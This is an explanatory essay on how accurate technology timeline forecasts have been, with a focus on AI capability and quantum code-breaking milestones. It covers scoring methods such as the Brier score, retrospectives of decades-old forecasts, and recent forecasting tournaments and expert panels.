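# How accurate technology timeline forecasts are, and how sudden capability jumps should change confidence in them

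## What a technology timeline forecast is and how it is scored

Technology forecasting tries to predict what machines and techniques people will invent, when, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. The National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), dates its start as an organized discipline to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote a survey of future military technology for the U.S. Army Air Forces. A timeline forecast states when a technology will reach a defined milestone, ideally as a set of probabilities.

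Two recent forecasts, one for AI and one for quantum computing, each give a range of probabilities that a technology will arrive within a set time. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break widely used encryption within given periods. The answers averaged 28 to 49 percent for ten years and 51 to 70 percent for fifteen. Mosca and Piani (2024) explain in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* that these averages are ranges because each expert picks a band of likelihood, and the higher average uses the top of every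 band.

Governments and companies plan around technology timeline forecasts. How accurate have they been? If forecasters in one field tend to be too early or too late, can we infer anything about forecasters in another? How much confidence should people lose in a forecast, or in a forecaster, after a surprise? And if AI capabilities suddenly jump, should the expected date of a code-breaking quantum computer change too?

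### The two milestones in plain words

RSA is an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, almost all earlier ciphers required sender and receiver to share a secret key beforehand. With RSA, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick by hand. Finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer, and the difference grows enormously with the size of the numbers. In RSA-2048, a standard version that helps protect banking and software updates, the product has 617 digits, according to Farkas (2026), in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*.

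An ordinary computer might need billions of years to find the prime factors of a large number, while a powerful enough quantum computer could do it in minutes, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The quantum computer would use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can start from 2 and repeatedly double it, keeping only the remainder after division by 15 each time. The sequence runs 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeats. Its length is 4, so 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15, and it splits into (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), or 3 × 5. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to trace, but a quantum computer can find its length without going through the terms one by one.

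The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* defines a cryptographically relevant quantum computer as one that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The date it arrives already matters, because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists.

AI progress has no single defining milestone, so researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule. Anyone can use them to compare this year's system with last year's. For example, FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems. Benchmark scores are easy to forecast and check, but they are a proxy for what people care about, and forecasters disagree about how good a proxy they are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects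 advanced AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for multi-decade timelines. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same scores next year but differ by decades on when AI will match humans.

### A year and a probability distribution

People usually want a forecast to give a single year, but that year can mean different things. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress leading to superhuman systems in 2027, and many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to it explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the one they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. It tends to fall after the modal year because the milestone could be delayed by decades but cannot arrive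 before today.

Confusing a forecast's modal year with its median can show a change of mind that never happened. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared the old modal year of Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, with his new median. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so starting from the modal year, 2027, adds about a year to the delay.

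Even a correctly labeled median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) examines the distribution that Kokotajlo held early in 2026 (he has since replaced it) for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. The middle 80 percent of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks a sensible policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive. He admits that this understates how much the distribution tells us, but he prefers it to "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

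The table below shows two invented forecasts, made at the end of 2026, with the same median date.

| Chance that the milestone arrives by the end of | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5% | 35% |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% |
| 2041 | 90% | 60% |
| 2056 | 99% | 75% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2036, but the broad one puts seven times as much probability on the next five years and leaves a one-in-four chance that the milestone still won't have been reached in thirty years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to finish their most urgent encryption changes by January 2031, a deadline that a cryptographer cites in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. The shared median is almost useless to anyone working to that deadline, who needs the probability in the first row.

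Real forecasts look more like the right-hand column. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020) concerns when such a machine will first factor one of the RSA numbers, a published list of test cases of increasing size. In July 2025 the median forecast was January 2040. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before May 2032 and a quarter after November 2056, with 8 percent beyond 2100. Since December 2024, the median had moved only eight months later, but the upper quartile had moved more than three years later, so someone who followed only the median would have missed most of the change. Forecasts for the platform's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) were also spread further after the median than before it. In February 2025 the median was April 2030, and the lower and upper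 quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038.

### Calibration and the Brier score

There are standard ways to grade probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 90 percent chance, about nine in ten of them happen. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, because some 90 percent forecasts should fail.

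The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a number on each answer. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one person gives an event a 90 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent. If the event does not happen, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The more confident forecast is therefore better by 0.15 when the event happens and worse by 0.45 when it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so that is a useful baseline.

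The squaring also removes any reward for exaggeration. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends only on p, which the forecaster can't change. The first is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 30 percent of comparable past projects met their deadlines. This is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. A person who says 30 percent about every new project will be well calibrated if the pattern holds, and will score 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual projects. A skilled forecaster beats that score by telling likely successes from likely failures. For a machine that nobody has built, even the base rate is debatable, because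 people can disagree about which past technologies are comparable.

One can apply the Brier score to a timeline forecast by splitting it into yes-or-no questions, one for each row of the table above. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the narrow forecast scores 0.90 on the 2031 question and the broad one scores 0.42. If it arrives in 2034, they score 0.0025 and 0.12 on the same question. Both score 0.25 on the 2036 question regardless of when the milestone arrives. But because a single arrival date settles every question, splitting a forecast into more questions produces more scores but hardly any more evidence.

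The National Research Council points out that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. It proposes instead to judge a forecast by whether the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This is a reasonable test for buyers of forecasts to want, but it is harder to check than a Brier score because nobody can see the decisions that would have been made without the forecast.

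### Milestones that nobody has reached

The Metaculus question on quantum factoring opened in February 2020 and is scheduled to resolve on December 31, 2099. Until a machine factors one of the numbers in the question, people can score only forecasts about past years, all of which ended without the milestone being reached. This makes late forecasts look better than they should, because forecasters who expected the milestone early have already lost points, while those who expect it far too late score well until it is reached. Scoring only milestones that have been reached creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that will arrive late.

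A partial remedy is to grade predictions about intermediate steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing measured progress in 2025 with the pace they had predicted. Progress was 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace when they grouped the predictions by category. When they treated each prediction separately, the mean was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. They preferred the lower figures. A forecaster can still predict the intermediate steps correctly and get the final outcome wrong if those steps matter less than expected.

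### How wording decides the result

People who answer "When will human-level AI arrive?" may be answering different questions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) contrasts two researchers' interpretations. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson meant AI that could do around 80 percent of human jobs. Predicted dates are also ambiguous, since one person may name the year when arrival becomes more likely than not and another the year when it seems almost certain.

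Precise definitions help, but the forecast date depends heavily on which definition is used. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. Companies often leave the definition to others. Anthropic, an AI developer, predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a testable version before putting the chance at around 6 percent. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a question about AI writing papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, needed repeated clarification after it opened. Its rules required the AI to do novel research autonomously and, in general, repeatedly, with some allowance for a single achievement of exceptional importance. Manifold's *Which arrives first*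 used the same definition to compare the arrival of such an AI with that of a quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048. In December 2025 it gave the AI a 74 percent chance of arriving first and the quantum computer 15 percent, with 11 percent for neither by 2040. Few people had traded, so these probabilities are weak evidence, and any clarification of the first market would have changed what they meant.

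Ord defends some vagueness in forecasts. Whether AI has met a checkable milestone, such as being able to do 99 percent of remote jobs, can depend on the last 1 percent. Those might be jobs that the law reserves for people, which have little to do with whether AI is transforming the world. He would rather forecast what matters, even if it can't be defined precisely. He may well be right for planning, but vagueness is a serious defect when testing how good forecasters are, because it lets them argue about the outcome afterward.

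The wording of an encryption forecast also affects how it is scored. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on December 2, 2026, U.S. security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency did not specify which systems, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the cause could be a better quantum algorithm, better quantum error correction or a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, and that no public information favors any of these explanations. If an ordinary computer breaks RSA-2048, a forecast of "the end of RSA" will have come true, but a forecast that a quantum computer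 will break it will remain open.

### Demonstration and deployment

A technology can work once in a laboratory years before anyone can afford to use it, and longer still before it is common. In December 2024 the Metaculus median for the first quantum factoring of any RSA number was May 2039. For Metaculus' *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key*, which concerns a 2048-bit key, the median was August 2045. Part of the six-year gap exists because the first question allows a much smaller number, and only 39 people had answered the second. Dates can also differ because of secrecy. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, recalled that in 2023 he had estimated a 50 percent chance of a secret quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 by 2029, and the same chance of a public one by 2032. Only the public machine could settle a forecasting question on time, although a bank with secrets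 to keep would care more about the hidden one.

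## What happened to forecasts made decades ago

Researchers can now check old technology forecasts for years that have passed, such as 2000. They collect forecasts from old books and reports, drop the ones too vague to judge, and decide which came true, often with a panel of judges. They can then compare success rates by field, forecasting method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking. The published rates range from 14 to 89 percent, too widely to give a single figure for the accuracy of technology forecasts. Much of the spread comes from how researchers score the forecasts.

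### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that a review of the list found fewer than half of the forecasts both good and on time. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no more than about 50 percent were correct in any of the eight other fields, which included materials, defense, aerospace and health.

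In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser re-examined Albright's result for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. He explains that eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the forecast might still come true, and 4 and 5 meant that it was wrong to different degrees. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

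Under this strict rule, a forecast could fail even if three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. If six judges gave it a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, the average was 2.25 and it failed. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, wondered why the panel's success rate was so much lower than others he had seen, so he marked the same 100 forecasts himself and tried to be strict. He found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000, which supports the panel's figure. He judged another 25 percent to be close, and counting those as successes would raise the rate to 74 percent.

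The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, which appeared on the list twice, and nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably endorse all but 5 to 10 percent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of them to come true. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they suggested even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list likelier than that. The argument is good but not conclusive, because, as Muehlhauser also notes, they denied that the book was an attempt to "predict" any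 particular aspect of the future. If he is right, they were severely overconfident. Someone who gives 100 events a 90 percent chance each and sees 45 of them happen gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

Albright says the computing forecasts succeeded because the underlying technologies had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable. That trend was already visible in 1967, and it continued. Kahn and Wiener could predict that businesses would use computers everywhere without foreseeing any particular invention.

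### Larger samples and a two-sided time limit

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, affected accuracy. They had 310 forecasts that they could check against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). An extension for the U.S. Defense Department raised the number of checked forecasts to 1,055, out of 2,279 that analysts had extracted from old documents.

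Under their marking rule, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 spans 30 years, so the event had to happen between 1991 and 2009. An invention that arrived in 1985 counted as a failure, just like one that never arrived.

By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those looking further. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports these rates in its review of earlier work. Fye and colleagues found that only the time span and the method made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate. Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened, which suggests that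 experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when.

They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is a reason not to add ten years to every technology forecast, but the result covers only events that have happened. The comparison leaves out a machine that was predicted for 1985 and still hasn't been built, although that forecast was plainly too early.

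A follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned shows how many forecasts can drop out this way. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts for ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, on subjects from population to spaceflight, and could check 435 of them. Removing 12 outliers left 423, of which only 236 had an arrival date to compare with the prediction. Those 236 again showed no overall tendency to predict arrival too early or too late. Some of the missing forecasts concerned things like a country's population in a given year, where "too early" may mean little. Others predicted inventions that hadn't appeared.

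Nearly all the expert forecasts in that sample came from one report, which the research organization RAND published in 1964. Of the 58 forecasts left after outliers were removed, 19 described events that had happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts expected. Part of that gap may not be real, because a few predictions seem to describe things that already existed. The experts predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but armies had had the bazooka since 1942. Most of the other 39 events hadn't happened at all. The experts therefore look too cautious if we count only the events that happened, and too optimistic if we count the rest.

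Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. Success rates were 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. Both findings can be right, because Mullins had no short-range forecasts to compare. The margin of error allowed for a success also grew with the time span, from three years either side at ten years to nine at thirty, so the success rate could stay flat even if longer-range forecasts missed by many more years.

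The success rates themselves are harder to reconcile. Mullins used the same 30 percent rule as Fye and colleagues but found that about a third of long-range forecasts succeeded, while they had found 14 percent. For technology alone, Mullins's figure was 37 percent. Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigor, so the choice of forecasts may explain some of the difference.

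The statistics don't support Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method beat random guessing. Mullins estimated that random dates would have succeeded 21 percent of the time, then tested whether any method did significantly worse. None did, but that doesn't show that all of them did better, and expert forecasts succeeded only 17 percent of the time. The evidence is much stronger for forecasts from numerical trends, which succeeded 49 percent of the time. Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, was also unconvinced by its model of random guessing.

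### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, reached a far more favorable conclusion about forecast accuracy. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge and could give partial credit. At least four scientists scored each prediction, and the average score was 0.76.

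Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use. The rule was generous on timing, since a technology that arrived fifteen years early still counted. No army had to adopt the technology, because they wanted to separate technical progress from politics and war. The rule is sensible if the purpose is to guide research spending, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well forecasters predict dates.

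They also counted the statements in two other ways. Eighty-one percent had a mark of at least one-half, and 89 percent pointed to a direction of research that was still active and promising. A forecast could pass the second test even if the predicted system did not exist.

The 38 statements about information, such as sensing, command systems and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. This difference depends less on how generous the scoring rule was, because the same judges marked both groups in the same way. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and Albright found a gap in the same direction.

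### The same predictions under different rules

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction, and asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions from their nonfiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb searched about a third of that nonfiction and sorted the predictions into correct, incorrect and ambiguous. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

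Karnofsky's success rates exclude ambiguous predictions. The table shows his counts for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and the last column shows the success rate if ambiguous predictions count as misses.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
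| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

How ambiguous predictions are counted matters most in the small categories that look most impressive. Asimov made ten difficult, dated predictions about technology, of which five were correct, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. His success rate is 83 percent if the ambiguous predictions are excluded and 50 percent if they count as failures. In 1964 he correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

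Karnofsky thinks these records are respectable for writers who were mostly guessing off the cuff. He accepts that old forecasters were too sure of themselves, but rejects the complaint that they couldn't say anything interesting with a reasonable chance of being right. Kahn and Wiener illustrate this useful distinction well. But Karnofsky was also defending his own argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century, and his verdict of "fine" is a judgment call for which he admits he had no benchmark.

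The measured accuracy of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts depends heavily on who grades them. According to Hines, Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, claimed that 78 percent of his forecasts were exactly right and just 3 percent were wrong. Karnofsky cites outside assessments of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of those for 2009, about as many were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52 percent were rated flatly false.

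### Forecasts that came out too early

Researchers made overoptimistic forecasts about AI long before Kurzweil's missed predictions for 2019. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, though the theorem's importance is debatable. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still can't do more than sixty years later.

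Simon's chess prediction fits the pattern that Fye and colleagues found, in which an expert correctly predicts that something will happen but is badly wrong about when. The prediction would count as correct if judged only on whether it eventually came true. The 30 percent rule allowed an error of three years, and the prediction was off by thirty.

Self-driving cars are a more recent case. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but its self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such promises were far too optimistic. On January 1, 2018, he published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Because he fixed the list in advance, he could not pick only his successes afterward. However, he grades the predictions himself,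 and many of them give only the earliest year he thought something could happen, which mainly tests whether he was too pessimistic.

Companies that grow meat from animal cells have also been too optimistic about their progress. In 2021 Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities, a research group, gathered 273 predictions about this cultured meat, many of them from the companies themselves. Of the 84 predictions whose dates had passed, only nine had come true. The full set is probably more accurate than this suggests, because the most optimistic predictions come due first. Companies that need investors also have a reason to name early dates, unlike disinterested forecasters.

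These three cases don't contradict the finding that forecasters predict dates that are too early about as often as dates that are too late. People remember these cases because the promises were widely publicized and the failures were embarrassing. Few people remember forecasts that were too late, such as one that put the arrival of satellite television ten years after it happened.

### Vague wording, selection and hindsight

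Muehlhauser looked for a good study of long-range forecasts and concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), that it is hard to learn much of value from old forecasts. One of his examples is a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Anyone judging the forecast now has to choose one of these meanings while already knowing about the internet.

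Hindsight also affects judgments of difficulty. Decades later, Arb's graders had to guess how far each prediction departed from what people thought when it was made. Muehlhauser would rather compare old forecasts with a simple baseline from the same date, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line projection, but such baselines rarely exist. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster with a high success rate was skilled or just predicted the obvious.

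Researchers can also change a forecast while preparing it for grading. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain assertions that the technology would be available by 2020. That may be unavoidable when judges need a definite claim to grade, but it removes the forecaster's doubt. Old forecasts also usually lack stated probabilities, so we can count how many came true but can seldom measure their calibration. Modern forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by collecting probabilities on fixed questions in advance.

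Choosing which forecasts to examine is just as hard. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list famous successes, while skeptics list famous failures. A systematic search helps, but its results still depend on which documents survive and which claims someone can check. Mullins could verify only 57 percent of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess.

All these studies evaluate predictions that somebody made, so none counts the technologies that arrived without a forecast. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their own work. Forecasters could have an excellent success rate and still have missed the most important invention.

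### Whether errors in one field carry over to another

Transfer means using forecasters' errors in one field to correct forecasts in another. For example, if AI milestones arrive five years earlier than forecast, we might move the forecasts for quantum computers five years earlier. This makes sense only if forecasters in both fields tend to err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The old forecasts give little support for applying a routine correction to new ones. Albright's overall success rate of about 45 percent would have been a bad guide both to computing, where forecasters did much better, and to most other fields, where many did worse. Mullins found that 41 percent of forecasts about population succeeded but only 18 percent of those about the economy. Mullins also searched for a combination of attributes, such as subject, method and time span, that would predict a forecast's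 accuracy, and found none. The search could detect only very strong relationships, so weaker ones could exist.

Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others among the forecasts of 1967, in the sample of Fye and colleagues, where computers and robots did better than other technologies, and among the military forecasts of the 1990s. Because the pattern appears in three separate collections, it is unlikely to be chance. But a forecast doesn't deserve extra trust just because it involves a computer. Simon and Kurzweil were making predictions about computers too. Forecasters could safely predict more computers in offices because chips were getting cheaper, but they had no comparable trend for predicting human-level thinking.

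Albright's explanation therefore seems more useful than the field's name, although it remains a hypothesis. Fye and colleagues couldn't explain the advantage from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons far from obvious. The explanation also depends on a trend that lasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and went on to propose a law of accelerating progress in technology and thought. By 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. Judging whether a trend is likely to hold requires statistical tests as well as a good fit to past data.

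This evidence doesn't show whether current forecasts for quantum computers are too early or too late. Quantum computers process information, like the technologies that forecasters handled well, but they are also unusually difficult physical machines to build. We also can't assume that specialists' forecasts are more reliable. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. If specialists had no clear advantage even in their own fields, a good or bad forecasting record in AI is weak grounds for adjusting a date in quantum computing.

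## Forecasting tournaments and panels on AI progress

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of the guesswork in grading old forecasts, because the organizers decide in advance how they will settle each question and know the participants' backgrounds. Nobody can quietly drop failed forecasts afterward. Everyone answers the same questions, so the organizers can also compare specialists with outsiders.

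Tournaments on AI are recent, and almost all the AI questions with known answers looked no more than about three years ahead. They test whether people can forecast benchmark scores over the next few years, which is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can forecast human-level AI.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were specialists in one of these subjects. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests who usually aren't specialists in the subject they're forecasting. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

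By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The most striking misses were on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text. The fourth measure was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

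| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. On the olympiad, treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have had a better score, 0.25.

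Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to outperform two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many of the questions concerned rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, though assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of the AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

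### The same tournament on climate technology

The tournament also gives more direct evidence than the old forecasts on whether a forecasting record in one technology carries over to another, because its forecasters answered questions about several technologies at the same time. On climate technology they made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster expected 320,000 tonnes a year and the median specialist 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

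A general rule that forecasters underestimate technological progress would have improved superforecasters' 2022 forecasts on AI, which were too slow. Applied to their hydrogen forecast, the same correction would have lowered it from $4.50 and moved it further from the truth.

These are only two climate results, and both depend on investment and construction as well as research, whereas a benchmark score can rise as soon as a company releases a better model. Quantum computers are also large, expensive machines to build, so hydrogen plants might be a closer comparison than chatbots, but that is a guess about which similarity matters.

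A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred across 12 subject areas, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Good calibration over a mixed set of questions can hide errors in opposite directions, just as parity over 38 questions hid large misses on AI.

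### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute started a three-year panel, usually called LEAP, that surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people who worked in industry, and 157 economists or research staff at policy think tanks. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

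Many of the panel's forecasts were for the end of 2026, and actual results passed several of them well before then. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared his own and other people's answers with what happened. The table combines his results, from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), with the institute's reports.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
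|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Median expert: 14% | 33% soon after the survey, 53% by Todd's count |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
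| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The least accurate forecast was for FrontierMath. Todd expected AI systems to score 97 percent in 2030, but they came within three percentage points of that more than three years early.

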